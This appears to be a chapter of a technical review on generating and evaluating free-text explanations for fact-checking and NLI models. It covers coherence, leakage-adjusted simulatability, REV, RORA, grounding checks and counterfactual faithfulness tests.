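Extracts often omit the step that connects the evidence to the verdict, because no single sentence in the source states it. A system that writes new text can supply that step and put technical terms into plain words. It can also make things up, which readers can't detect without checking the source.

### Ranking the evidence, then writing a summary

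Kotonya and Toni built an early system of this kind for PUBHEALTH in 2020. They expected new text to be especially useful for health claims, because lay readers may not understand the vocabulary of the original articles. The system works in three steps:

1. Sentence-BERT, a model that represents the meaning of a sentence as a list of numbers, ranks the article's sentences by their similarity to the claim.
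2. A classifier reads the claim with the five highest-ranked sentences and labels it true, false, mixture or unproven.
3. A summariser, already trained on news stories, reads the claim with all the ranked sentences and writes the explanation.

The summariser doesn't receive the verdict and the classifier doesn't receive the explanation, so the design is *p*(*y* | *x*) · *p*(*z* | *x*), and nothing makes the verdict and the explanation agree. Kotonya and Toni left that problem to future work.

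A summariser trained on the health claims in PUBHEALTH scored 32.3 on ROUGE-1, and one trained on fact-checks and news about other subjects scored 31.4. Both scores are only slightly higher than the 29.0 for copying the first three sentences of the article. One claim was that under Obamacare, Medicare covers patients aged 76 and over only if their primary care physician admits them to hospital. The PUBHEALTH summariser wrote about paying a deductible, which isn't in the claim, and added, "It's not the same age limit on medicare coverage."

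### Three kinds of coherence

Because word overlap reveals little about such failures, Kotonya and Toni defined three properties that a natural language inference classifier can check. Let *C* be the claim and *e*₁, …, *e*ₙ the sentences of the explanation:

- **Strong global coherence:** every *e*ᵢ entails *C*.
- **Weak global coherence:** no *e*ᵢ entails the negation of *C*, so each sentence either supports the claim or is neutral towards it.
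- **Local coherence:** no *e*ᵢ entails the negation of any *e*ⱼ, so no two sentences contradict each other.

The global properties don't suit refutations. A good explanation of the Queen verdict contradicts the claim, because it gives November as the release month instead of December. Kotonya and Toni therefore counted contradictions as neutral when the claim's label was "false". Under that rule, every explanation of a false claim, even a bad one, has weak global coherence. A single sentence that wrongly confirmed the December date would satisfy all three properties.

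Five people judged explanations of 25 claims, and three inference classifiers judged the whole test set. The table gives the percentage of explanations with each property according to the people, then according to one of the classifiers.

| Explanations | Strong global | Weak global | Local |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists' | 76.8 / 2.7 | 98.4 / 87.5 | 65.6 / 54.8 |
| Summariser trained on other subjects | 53.6 / 0.7 | 88.8 / 84.6 | 58.1 / 50.2 |
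| Summariser trained on health claims | 60.4 / 2.5 | 76.8 / 84.0 | 59.3 / 62.4 |

The gap for strong global coherence probably arose because people judged whether an explanation was relevant to the claim, and relevance is a much easier standard to meet than entailment. Kotonya and Toni concluded that classifiers approximate human judgement reliably for the other two properties, though they wanted a larger study to confirm it. The figures are less encouraging, because people found the journalists' explanations the most locally coherent, while all three classifiers gave higher scores to those from the summariser trained on health claims.

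### Extracts against GPT-2

*Extractive and Abstractive Explanations for Fact-Checking and Evaluation of News* (Kazemi, Li and colleagues, 2021) directly compares copying sentences from an article with writing new text. Its extractive method, Biased TextRank, needs no training. To rank an article's sentences, it links them by similarity and simulates a walk along the links that repeatedly restarts at sentences resembling the claim. The five highest-ranked sentences become the explanation.

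To generate new text, they fine-tuned a 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on articles, claims and human explanations. The model sometimes produced gibberish or repetitive text, so they removed the least relevant sentences from the article, one at a time, and ran the model again.

Kazemi and colleagues used LIAR-PLUS and 1,650 reviews from a site that assessed American health journalism. The site's reviewers asked the same questions about each story, such as whether it covered the cost of a treatment, and explained their answers. Kazemi and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict from the generated explanations whether a story had satisfied each question.

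| Test | Extracts | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| LIAR-PLUS: ROUGE-1 against journalists' justifications | 30.90 | 24.01 |
| Health news: ROUGE-1 against reviewers' explanations | 19.41 | 20.02 |
| Health news: classifier accuracy | 65.7% | 64.4% |
| Health news: classifier F1 for satisfactory answers | 56.7 | 49.0 |

GPT-2's text was slightly closer to the reviewers' wording, but the extracted sentences were more useful to the classifiers. One reason may be that GPT-2 was trained only on stories that had satisfied the question, with an average of 849 examples. None of these examples showed how to explain that a story failed to mention costs, so GPT-2 may have written about costs anyway, which would have kept the classifier from detecting the omission.

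An example from LIAR-PLUS, a claim that nearly half of Oregon's children are poor, shows a more basic problem. According to the fact-check, 23% lived below the federal poverty level and another 21% were in low-income families, so the speaker had merged two categories. The extract repeats the claim, but its last sentence corrects the share of poor children to about a quarter.

GPT-2 wrote that about 47% of the children "are not poor", which implies that 53% are. It then wrote that the share who are poor is "not half yet", and then that it is "actually closer to half". The sentences are grammatical, but a reader could not reach a verdict from them.

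### What later models changed

Russo, Tekiroğlu and Guerini (2023), in *Benchmarking the Generation of Fact Checking Explanations*, found that extracting sentences and writing new text work best in combination. They selected the sentences most similar to the claim and gave them to summarisers with up to 738 million parameters. On a cleaned version of LIAR-PLUS, the selected sentences alone scored 39.3 on ROUGE-1. Summarisers not trained on fact-checks scored 20.6 to 33.6, and those fine-tuned on the dataset and also given the claim scored 44.8 to 47.6.

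Much of that gain came from imitating PolitiFact's style. Russo and colleagues also fine-tuned summarisers on explanations from the British site Full Fact, which average 30 words, compared with 114 in the PolitiFact data. These summarisers scored at most 27.4 on PolitiFact claims, well below simple extraction. Russo and colleagues attribute the drop to style, since the text was no worse. Imitating PolitiFact could also cause errors. Its explanations usually end with a rating, and the summarisers trained on them sometimes rated a true claim false.

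Newly written text sometimes supplied a step in the reasoning that the extracted sentences lacked. For the false claim that Covid-19 vaccinations had caused 1,400 deaths in the UK, the extract repeated the claim and gave an official count of deaths following vaccination. The summariser wrote that a death after vaccination does not prove that the vaccine caused it, which is why the claim is misleading. However, its summary also described the claim as "technically correct".

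In *Tell Me Why*, Zarharan, Wullschleger and colleagues (2024) also used PUBHEALTH to test GPT-4 and other large language models. The models read GPT-3.5's summaries of the articles and were either given the correct verdict to explain or asked to predict one and explain it. Five people then judged 52 explanations from each of ten set-ups.

The first five criteria required an explanation to include everything important, add nothing from outside the claim and summary, lead the reader to the correct verdict, and avoid contradicting itself or the summary. The other two required it not to repeat the claim or repeat information.

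| Author | Verdict | ROUGE-1 | Met five criteria | Met all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no examples | supplied | 25 | 73% | 37% |
| GPT-4, no examples | predicted | 26 | 58% | 38% |
| Vicuna-13B, with examples | predicted | 26 | 67% | 48% |
| Vicuna-13B, fine-tuned | supplied | 36 | 37% | 25% |
| Journalists | – | – | 25% | 19% |

Vicuna, a small open model, got the highest ROUGE score after it was fine-tuned on the journalists' explanations, but far fewer of its explanations than of GPT-4's met the first five criteria. A system that closely matches the journalists' explanations therefore also copies their faults.

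The journalists' low score is partly unfair. Half of their explanations failed the criterion about outside information, probably because the journalists had consulted sources that the summary didn't cover. Readers might welcome that information.

Contradictions like the one in the Oregon example seem to have become less common. Between 81% and 89% of GPT-4's explanations had local coherence as measured by a newer inference classifier, compared with 75% of the journalists'. But these automatic scores correlated only weakly with the human judgements.

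Newer, more capable models than GPT-4 don't necessarily write explanations that are easier to check. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) reports that larger models, further training after the initial phase, rephrasing and better-calibrated confidence did not consistently make justifications easier to verify. For factual questions, it proposes adding external fact-checking, because the model can't supply the necessary information itself.

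### One model for the verdict and the explanation

In *E-BART*, Brand, Roitero and colleagues argued that a separate explainer does not describe the classifier's own decision or make the classifier more transparent. They adapted BART, a language model from around 2020, to produce both the verdict and its explanation. They trained it on e-FEVER, a dataset with explanations written by GPT-3.

E-BART writes the explanation first, then runs it back through the part of the network that wrote it and takes the verdict from the internal state at the end. This is a form of explain-then-predict in which the input is still available, so the verdict does not have to depend on the explanation.

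Using one model to both predict verdicts and write explanations reduced accuracy only slightly. E-BART got 78.2% of verdicts right, compared with 78.9% for a similar model that only classified. To test whether explanations matched verdicts, Brand and colleagues trained a "judge" model to predict the verdict from the claim and explanation. Its predictions matched E-BART's verdicts 86.8% of the time when it read E-BART's explanations, and the separate classifier's verdicts 85.8% of the time when it read the separate explainer's text.

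Brand and colleagues acknowledge that this is not conclusive, and one percentage point is a small gain. Separately trained models will also often agree if both are usually right. The joint design didn't prevent mismatches. For the claim that the network CBS aired *The Millers*, E-BART's verdict was "supported", but its explanation first stated that the show was on CBS and then cast doubt on whether CBS had aired it.

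Another experiment tested whether E-BART's explanations helped people judge claims. Crowdworkers judged 52 FEVER claims true or false, with ten judgements per claim. One group saw only the claims, and the other also saw the explanations. The reported accuracy of individual judgements rose from 70% to 74% with explanations, although the published counts give 73% rather than 74%. The accuracy of the majority vote rose from 83% (43 claims) to 90% (47 claims).

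The explanations mainly made the crowdworkers more sceptical. They accepted false claims less often (93 times out of 260, down from 122) but rejected true claims more often (47 times, up from 34). This is a net improvement, but only over having no help. The crowdworkers might have done as well or better with the Wikipedia sentences that E-BART received as input.

### Testing whether the source supports the explanation

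Newly written explanations need testing for grounding more than extracted sentences do. The usual check, which uses a natural language inference classifier, often fails because sentences in an explanation depend on their context. For example, a classifier can't judge "Such posts are typically part of a scam" without knowing which posts "such posts" refers to.

Xing, Baldwin and Lau (2025), in *Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations*, devised a test that keeps the context. They gave language models 100 political claims with their verdicts and numbered evidence passages, and asked for explanations that cited the passages. They removed the citations of one passage from each explanation and asked annotators to find every sentence that should cite it. If the citations were accurate, the annotators should have chosen the sentences that originally cited that passage.

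GPT-4's explanations had a sentence-level F1 of 0.74 when GPT-4 had chosen the evidence passages and 0.63 when people had. GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model scored about 0.5. Because people checked only one passage per explanation, Xing and colleagues also had GPT-4 check every passage. With GPT-4's annotations the order reversed, and explanations scored 0.67 with passages chosen by people and 0.60 with passages chosen by GPT-4. GPT-4's annotations agreed with the human ones much better (0.65) than those of two inference classifiers did (0.34 and 0.29).

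Only 31% of GPT-4's explanations cited their sources accurately throughout when GPT-4 was also the annotator, even though people had chosen the evidence and the threshold was a lenient 0.6. This figure depends heavily on the annotator, since the same explanations scored 66% with GPT-3.5 and 19% with a small Mistral model. The test may also be too strict when two passages make the same point, because an annotator may assign a sentence to the wrong one even though both support it.

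More recent checkers give more detail than a single label. *InFi-Check* (2026) criticises earlier checkers for giving a whole response one label without justification, and introduces a model that identifies the kind of error. In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to detect unsupported text and explain its decision. Despite its name, FaithLens tests grounding. The model outperformed GPT-5.2 and o3 across 12 tasks.

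### Why a grounded explanation can be unfaithful

None of these checks involves the classifier that reached the verdict. Xing and colleagues used no such classifier in their experiment, because the verdicts came with the dataset. They intended the generator to make a fact-checking classifier easier to interpret, but an explanation from a separate generator can cite every source correctly and still give the wrong reason for the classifier's verdict.

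Some systems deliberately produce several explanations of the same verdict. In *Same Verdict, Different Readers*, Wen, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a model to rewrite an explanation to suit a reader's background and preferences. For the training data, a language model wrote four versions of each explanation, including one organised around the evidence and one in plain language. Another model checked that each version preserved the verdict and that the evidence supported its statements, which Wen and colleagues call "factual fidelity". This check can keep a rewrite from adding errors, but if the original explanation misrepresented the classifier, all four versions could too and still pass.

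Researchers have to change a classifier's input and observe its verdict to find out what it used. In *Explaining the Role of Evidence in Data-Driven Fact-Checking*, Bussotti, Baraldi and colleagues (2026) did this with whole pieces of evidence instead of words. They adapted LIME and a related method, SHAP, to estimate how much each piece affected the verdicts of five fact-checking systems, and found that these estimates could reveal patterns and potential problems in the systems' behaviour. The method produces a list of influential evidence, so someone still has to write the explanation.

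### What readers use

Readers can often use both the explanation and the evidence. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) studied which they rely on. Its 208 participants each saw eight claims, with a verdict from Qwen2.5-14B (an open model from 2024) and the model's certainty as a percentage. Half of the verdicts were wrong, and half had a certainty below 50%. Participants could click to open two evidence documents, and had five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

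The researchers divided participants into three groups. One received an explanation of the verdict, another received an explanation of why the model was certain or uncertain, and the third received only a sentence restating the verdict and certainty. After each decision, participants marked which information they had used. The table gives the percentage of decisions for which they marked each source.

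| Information used | All | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 67.8 | 71.0 | 64.8 | 67.8 |
| Explanation | 51.8 | 61.4 | 59.5 | 34.4 |
| Verdict | 41.1 | 45.8 | 40.0 | 37.5 |
| Certainty | 31.0 | 31.0 | 27.1 | 34.8 |
| Own knowledge | 20.3 | 15.8 | 19.6 | 25.5 |

People generally treated the evidence as the most dependable basis for a decision, although in the group with uncertainty explanations its lead over the explanation was not statistically significant. They still didn't trust it completely. They saw the documents with the source names removed, and some tried to guess how reliable a document was from its style or its use of statistics.

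Explanations did save some reading. Without them, 83% of participants opened both documents for every claim, compared with 57% of those given verdict explanations and 55% of those given uncertainty explanations. People who trusted the system more tended to use the explanations more and the evidence less, though both correlations were weak.

The explanations did not measurably help people distinguish right verdicts from wrong ones. Participants with verdict explanations used 76% of the correct verdicts and 39% of the incorrect ones, compared with 73% and 36% for those without. Warren and colleagues suggest that access to the evidence compensated for the lack of an explanation. It may also have protected people from misleading explanations, but this can't be confirmed because every participant had the evidence.

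The evidence was also unusually easy to reach because the documents were on the same page, and 64% of all participants opened both for every claim. In earlier studies cited by Warren and colleagues, people opened linked sources only 10% to 28% of the time. Readers of an ordinary fact-check may therefore depend more on the explanation.

Some participants used the explanations to judge how the model had reached its verdict, and one reported spotting "errors in the AI's logic" this way. But for the verdict explanations, the researchers had told the model to justify its verdict by citing or summarising the evidence. They did not test whether these justifications matched what the model had relied on, so the errors the participant found may have played no part in the verdict.

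## Does an explanation give a reason or only restate the verdict?

A free-text explanation can cite its sources correctly and still be useless if it only rephrases the verdict. One way to measure its usefulness is simulatability, which is how much better an observer can predict a model's verdict with the explanation than without it. The observer, who may be a person or another model, has to predict what the model answered even when that answer was wrong.

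Free-text explanations pass this test too easily. If the explanation of the Queen verdict were "This claim is refuted", every observer would predict the verdict correctly without learning the reason for it. Researchers call this label leakage. Few explanations state the verdict so directly, but their wording often reveals it.

### Guessing the verdict from the explanation

Camburu and colleagues trained a network to predict e-SNLI's labels from the human-written explanations, without showing it the sentence pairs. It predicted 96.83% of the test set labels correctly.

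This is partly because an explanation can make the label clear by giving the reason for it, as "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed" does for a contradiction. But the phrasing also differs between labels. Annotators often wrote "X implies Y" for entailment, "Just because X, doesn't mean Y" for neutral pairs, and "One cannot X and Y simultaneously" for contradiction.

Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, used these patterns to reverse explanations. For example, their program turned "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" into "Eat implies sleep", which keeps the content words but argues for a different label. They ran it on explanations written by a network trained on e-SNLI. All but 2.6% of the test set had an explanation with a pattern to swap or a "not" to delete.

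### One explanation for each label

Camburu and colleagues took the 96.83% as a good reason to build systems in which one network writes an explanation and a second predicts the label from that explanation alone. Kumar and Talukdar (2020), in *NILE*, objected that the first network has already chosen a label to write the explanation, so the second only has to recognise the explanation's form.

Their own system, NILE, has two steps:

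1. Three copies of GPT-2, each fine-tuned on the human explanations for one label, write explanations for every sentence pair. Each pair therefore gets an argument for entailment, one for contradiction and one for neutral.
2. A classifier reads the pair with each explanation and scores the three labels. The label with the highest score is the verdict, and the argument for it becomes the explanation.

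Every pair has explanations in all three forms, so the form no longer reveals which label is correct. But the classifier can still score explanations without using their content. Once it identifies which explanation argues for entailment, it can use the two sentences to predict whether the pair is an entailment and score that explanation accordingly.

Kumar and Talukdar tested whether explanations only restate the verdict by replacing each one with a random explanation that argued for the same label but came from another pair. The accuracy of one version of their classifier fell only from 91.6% to 88.1%, so it had made little use of the explanations' content. This version scores 33.8% without explanations because it cannot tell the labels apart, but it could nearly always recognise from the form of an unrelated explanation which label it argued for.

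They then added training examples in which the classifier had to score the real explanation above random ones for the same label. Accuracy was 91.3% with the real explanations and 35.3% with random ones. On the test set, the retrained system got 90.7% of labels right, compared with 91.5% for a similar classifier that read only the sentences.

A test of model sufficiency would have wrongly ranked the first classifier above the retrained one, even though the first had made little use of the explanations' content. Given only the explanations, the first classifier was right 69.4% of the time and the retrained one 46.1%.

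The retrained classifier's result is less impressive than it looks because the test closely resembles the extra training. A random explanation usually mentions people and objects that aren't in the pair, so the classifier may have learned only to check that the topics match. Kumar and Talukdar acknowledge that other shortcuts may remain. A harder test would use explanations that mention the right people and objects but give a bad reason.

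### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, changed the measure instead of the model. Their observer is T5-Base, a language model with 220 million parameters, which they trained to predict a model's verdicts from its inputs and explanations. During training they sometimes withheld the input or the explanation, so that the observer learned to use either one alone. They calculate the score in four steps:

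1. The observer predicts each verdict from the explanation alone. If it is right, the explanation counts as leaking.
2. The observer predicts each verdict from the input alone, and then from the input and the explanation together.
3. Within each group, leaking and non-leaking, they subtract the observer's accuracy with the input alone from its accuracy with both.
4. They take the plain average of the two differences, regardless of how many items each group contains.

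Suppose that 80 of 100 explanations leak, and that the observer's correct predictions rise as follows:

| Group | Items | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 50 | 72 | 22/80 = 0.275 |
| Not leaking | 20 | 10 | 13 | 3/20 = 0.15 |
| All | 100 | 60 | 85 | 25/100 = 0.25 |

The raw gain is 0.25, and the adjusted score is (0.275 + 0.15) / 2 = 0.2125. The adjusted score is lower because the leaking explanations now have half the weight instead of four-fifths.

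However, the adjustment doesn't remove the effect of leakage within the leaking group. All 22 extra correct predictions could come from explanations that merely state the verdict, and they would still raise the score. If every explanation leaks, the non-leaking group is empty and the score is undefined.

Small groups also make the score unreliable. With T5 as the observer, about 85% of the human explanations in CoS-E and about 97% of those in e-SNLI leak, so half of the e-SNLI score depends on about 3% of the explanations.

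Hase and colleagues don't consider leakage a fault in itself, since a good explanation often makes the verdict obvious. But the first step can't distinguish an explanation that only restates the verdict from one that gives a reason strong enough to settle it. An explanation that gives such a reason has reader sufficiency, which is usually a virtue.

Human explanations scored 4.3 percentage points on e-SNLI and 14.7 on CoS-E. The best of the four model designs scored 6.7 and 10.3. Like NILE, it wrote an explanation for every possible answer and then chose among them. The worst design scored −15.8 and −7.1, mainly because its non-leaking explanations misled the observer. The observer's plain accuracy on e-SNLI differed much less, at 98.4% with human explanations and 93.7% with the worst design's.

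Crowdworkers' ratings of the explanations did not follow the adjusted score. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the observer could guess the verdict from the explanation alone, though the difference was small (3.21 versus 3.02 out of 5 on e-SNLI). Asking people to rate explanations therefore doesn't solve the problem and may reward leakage.

### Subtracting a restatement

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, compare each explanation with a sentence that adds nothing. For the question of where to keep mushrooms fresh, with the answer "refrigerator", this sentence is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." Let *y* be the verdict, *z* the explanation and *b* the empty restatement. The score is:

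**REV** = log *g*(*y* | *z*, *b*) − log *g*′(*y* | *b*)

Here *g* and *g*′ are two evaluators, both fine-tuned versions of T5-Large. One predicts the verdict from the explanation and the restatement, the other from the restatement alone. If the probability of the verdict is 0.5 from the restatement alone and 0.8 once the explanation is added, the score is log(0.8/0.5), or about 0.47 with natural logarithms. A score of zero means the explanation adds nothing, and a negative score means it makes the verdict less probable.

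Human-written explanations averaged 0.79 on ECQA, 0.24 on CoS-E and 0.08 on e-SNLI. The low score for CoS-E fits the dataset's known faults, and explanations written by a T5 model scored higher on the same questions (0.41). Chen and colleagues attribute the even lower score on e-SNLI to explanations that follow patterns such as "A implies B".

Explanations may add little to the score on e-SNLI mainly because the restatement itself gives away the label. In "A dog running in the surf indicates a dog is at the beach," the evaluator can infer entailment from "indicates", so it may be almost certain of the label before it reads the explanation. Even an excellent explanation could then add very little.

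REV also misses some restatements. One ECQA question asks what is likely to happen if you do housework all day. A T5 model answered "get tired" and explained that "it's likely to happen if you are getting tired". The explanation gives no reason, but its REV score was 1.36, well above the average for human explanations in the same dataset.

### Removing the leaked words

Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) point out in *RORA* that people read the question before they judge an explanation, whereas REV's evaluators receive only the restatement. When Jiang and colleagues used the question itself as the explanation, it got a high REV score of 0.436, probably because comparing the question with the restatement reveals the answer.

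Their measure subtracts what an evaluator can predict from the input *x*, and aims to give no credit for leaked words:

**RORA** = average of [log *p*_Φ(*y* | *x*, *z*) − log *p*_Θ(*y* | *x*)]

Θ is an ordinary evaluator that never sees explanations. Training Φ, which does see them, takes three steps:

1. A small, simple model learns to predict the label from the explanation alone. Integrated gradients, one of the methods for ranking words by importance, shows which words it relies on. A model this simple can't follow much reasoning, so these words are probably leaks.
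2. A language model rewrites those words to suit each possible label in turn and leaves the rest of the explanation alone. The correct label stays the same, so the rewritten words are no longer a reliable clue to it.
3. Φ trains on all the versions, with a penalty that discourages it from relying on anything that differs between them.

Deleting the suspicious words would be simpler, but the gaps can also reveal what was removed. In English, a gap before a main verb in an unexpected tense often means that a negation is missing. Models learned to use such clues in pilot experiments.

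Jiang and colleagues tested the measures on ECQA and on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions whose human explanations are lists of relevant facts. They scored the human explanations with and without an added sentence such as "The answer is True", that sentence alone, and a restatement of the question and answer. A good measure should give similar scores to the two versions of the human explanations and lower scores to the other two texts. The scales differ, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

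| Dataset and measure | Human explanation | Human explanation plus answer | Restatement | Answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA, no correction for leakage | 0.121 | 0.673 | 0.505 | 0.673 |
| StrategyQA, leakage-adjusted | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |
| StrategyQA, REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| StrategyQA, RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| ECQA, leakage-adjusted | 0.365 | 0.373 | 0.425 | 0.506 |
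| ECQA, REV | 0.284 | 0.271 | 0.013 | −0.010 |
| ECQA, RORA | 1.30 | 1.33 | 0.325 | 0.025 |

Only RORA passed on both ECQA and CoS-E. REV passed on ECQA, but the leakage-adjusted score was higher for the bare answer there. On RORA, CoS-E's human explanations scored 0.398, only slightly more than the 0.325 for restatements.

These leaks were easy to detect because Jiang and colleagues had inserted the same few words each time. Natural leaks can be subtler. ECQA's explanations often rule out every wrong option by name, so an evaluator could choose the one left. A small model may not detect this pattern. RORA then wouldn't remove it, and some of the 1.30 could come from leakage.

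RORA also agreed with human ratings better than REV did. Crowdworkers rated the amount of new information in explanations by four language models, including GPT-4, and RORA ranked the models in the same order. For individual explanations, RORA's correlation with the ratings was only 0.36, compared with 0.05 for REV.

### Different observers, different scores

All these scores depend on the observer. When Hase and colleagues replaced T5-Base with RoBERTa-Large, the score for e-SNLI's human explanations fell from 4.3 to −1.1, so the same explanations, with the same labels, went from helping the observer to making no clear difference. Retraining all the models twice from different random starting points also changed the scores. The human explanations scored 1.7 and 5.3, and the worst design's score rose from −15.8 to about −5 both times.

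REV and RORA seem steadier, at least in how they rank explanations. Four evaluators gave different REV scores on ECQA but ranked the four sources of explanations in the same order. Replacing RORA's T5 evaluators with DeBERTaV3-large raised the score for StrategyQA's human explanations from 0.115 to 0.381 but didn't change their rank relative to the four language models' explanations.

How much an explanation adds will always depend partly on the information the observer already has, as with the population of Los Angeles County in the Rodney King claim. The observers in these studies were small models from before 2022. Current language models contain far more information, so they might gain little from an explanation that would help many people.

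### Informative but wrong about the model

An explanation can add new information without leaking the verdict and still be wrong about why the model reached it. Suppose again that a classifier refuted the Queen claim because of its wording. An explanation giving the album's release date would help an observer predict "refuted" and would probably score well on all three measures. It would score just as well if the classifier had compared the dates, because the measures use only the input, the verdict and the explanation.

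RORA doesn't need a classifier, because it tests how well an explanation supports the dataset's correct label. REV can use a model's own verdict, but a good score doesn't show that the verdict is right. Chen and colleagues used REV to score the reasoning that two large language models, GPT-3 and LaMDA, wrote before answering commonsense questions. The average scores were similar (0.92 for GPT-3 and 0.99 for LaMDA), although GPT-3 got 77% of the questions right and LaMDA only 59%.

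In one of their experiments, an explanation clearly missed the cause of the model's answer. They added random noise to the numbers that represent the input's words, and the T5 model's answer to the housework question changed from "get tired" to "backache". The model's explanation was that someone with backache can't move in a straight line, either forwards or backwards. This is false, and the noise had changed the answer, but the explanation scored 1.33, almost as much as the original explanation.

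An observer could learn more by using the explanation to predict the model's verdicts on other inputs. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) calls this idea counterfactual simulatability. If the classifier refuted the Queen claim because of the release date, it should accept the claim once someone corrects the date. A classifier that relied on the wording would still refute the corrected claim, and an observer who trusted the explanation would predict the wrong verdict.

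## How can one test whether a free-text explanation names what the model relied on?

Researchers test an extract by deleting it from the input and checking whether the classifier's confidence falls. They can't delete a free-text explanation, because it isn't part of the input. They could delete the input words it mentions, but free-text explanations often use words that aren't in the input. Giving the classifier only the explanation isn't a reliable test either, because the phrasing may reveal the verdict.

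Most tests change part of the input and observe whether the verdict and the explanation change. If the verdict changes, that part influenced the model, and researchers can check whether the explanation mentions it.

### Contradictions and shared inputs

One early test looked for explanations that contradict each other. Camburu and colleagues used their program for reversing explanations to attack a network trained on e-SNLI:

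1. The program reverses the network's explanation of a sentence pair.
2. A second network reads the first sentence of the pair and the reversed explanation, and writes a new second sentence that might lead to that explanation.
3. The original network explains the new pair. The attack succeeds if this explanation matches a reversed one word for word.

In one case, the first sentence described a man snowboarding in midair. When the second sentence was "A guy is outside in the snow", the network generated the explanation that snowboarding is done outside. When the second sentence was "The guy is outside", it generated the explanation that snowboarding is not done outside.

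The attack found 540 distinct contradictions from 9,824 test pairs. In a sample of 100, 82% of the new sentences were realistic, which suggests about 443 realistic contradictions, or 4.5% of the number of test pairs. The word-for-word match misses contradictions with different phrasing, so there are probably more.

Explanations that contradict each other show that something is wrong, but they may still be faithful. Camburu and colleagues imagine a system that answers questions about an image and explains one answer by the presence of a dog and another by its absence. The system may have recognised the dog while processing one question and missed it while processing the other. Both explanations would then be faithful, and the fault would lie in how the system recognises dogs. Consistent explanations can also be unfaithful, because a model that always gives the same false reason never contradicts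 itself.

Wiegreffe and colleagues tested whether the verdicts and explanations of a joint T5 model are connected. In their test of robustness equivalence, they added random noise to the numbers that represent the input's words. If the noise ruins the explanations but leaves the verdicts mostly unchanged, or the reverse, the two can't be strongly connected. They measured the quality of an explanation by how much it helped another model predict the correct label.

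On the first version of CoS-E, verdicts and explanations deteriorated at about the same noise level. Accuracy fell most as the variance of the noise rose from 15 to 20, and explanation quality was lowest at 20. For example, when asked what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends, the model answered "have fun" and gave a fitting explanation at variances up to 15. At 20, it returned fragments of the question and the explanation "a hamburger is a hamburger".

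Wiegreffe and colleagues' other test, feature importance agreement, uses gradients to rank the input words by their importance for the verdict and, separately, for the explanation. They masked the top 10%, 20% or 30% of words in one ranking, retrained the model, and measured how much worse the other output became. Masking the words that mattered for the explanation lowered the accuracy of the verdicts more than masking random words did, and masking the words that mattered for the verdict likewise did more damage to the explanations.

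The model passed both tests on e-SNLI and both versions of CoS-E, but Wiegreffe and colleagues describe passing as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. The tests are also easy to pass, because strong noise could ruin the outputs of two unrelated models at the same point, and almost any model needs a sentence's main nouns and verbs. Neither test evaluates the content of the explanation, so an explanation could depend on the word "hamburger" and still be wrong about how that word led to the answer.

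### Inserting words

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, devised a test that does check the content. Their counterfactual test has four steps:

1. The model gives a verdict and an explanation for an input.
2. A program inserts a word or a short phrase into the input, and the model runs again.
3. If the verdict stays the same, the program tries another insertion, up to 16 in total.
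4. If the verdict changes, the program checks whether any inserted word appears in the new explanation. If none does, the explanation counts as unfaithful.

In one e-SNLI pair, the first sentence describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument, and the second is "A tall person in a suit." The model labelled the pair neutral because not all men are tall. After the program changed the second sentence to "A tall person in a blue suit", the model labelled the pair a contradiction, which is reasonable because the suit is black. But its explanation, "A man is not a tall person", didn't mention the word "blue", which had changed the verdict.

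Atanasova and colleagues chose the insertions in two ways. First, they put a random adjective before a noun or a random adverb before a verb. Second, they trained a T5 model to fill gaps in a text with words that fit a given label, then used it to insert words that would fit a different label. They tested four explanation systems, all built on T5. The systems differed in whether the same model produced both the verdict and the explanation, and in whether the explanation was written for a particular label.

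For one of the joint models, random insertions changed the verdict on 38.85% of e-SNLI items. The explanation omitted the insertion in 60.38% of those cases. The test therefore showed that the explanations were unfaithful for 23.46% of all items (0.3885 × 0.6038 ≈ 0.2346).

The table gives the ranges across the four systems. ComVE is a dataset in which the model picks which of two sentences violates common sense.

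| Dataset | Verdict changed (random words) | Insertion omitted, if verdict changed (random words) | Unfaithful, of all items (random words) | Unfaithful, of all items (editor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 35–39% | 54–60% | 20–23% | 24–34% |
| CoS-E | 39–52% | 76–84% | 33–42% | 39–44% |
| ComVE | 34–42% | 74–83% | 26–31% | 32–41% |

The editor's results for e-SNLI are doubtful because the totals don't equal the product of the two rates reported with them. For the joint model above, 51.73% times 56.13% is 29.04%, but the reported total is 34.15%.

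Atanasova and colleagues stress that the totals also do not estimate how often explanations are unfaithful. The totals depend on how easily the verdict changes, so a classifier with very stable verdicts would get a low total even if its explanations omitted every influential word. Trying more insertions per item would probably raise the totals. The omission rate among changed verdicts is therefore better for comparing systems, though it still depends on which words the program inserts.

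The test can also misjudge individual explanations, because it checks for the inserted words themselves and would count an explanation that paraphrases them as unfaithful. One of the researchers read 800 explanations and found no paraphrases, so this was not a problem for these small models, but newer models may rephrase their input more freely.

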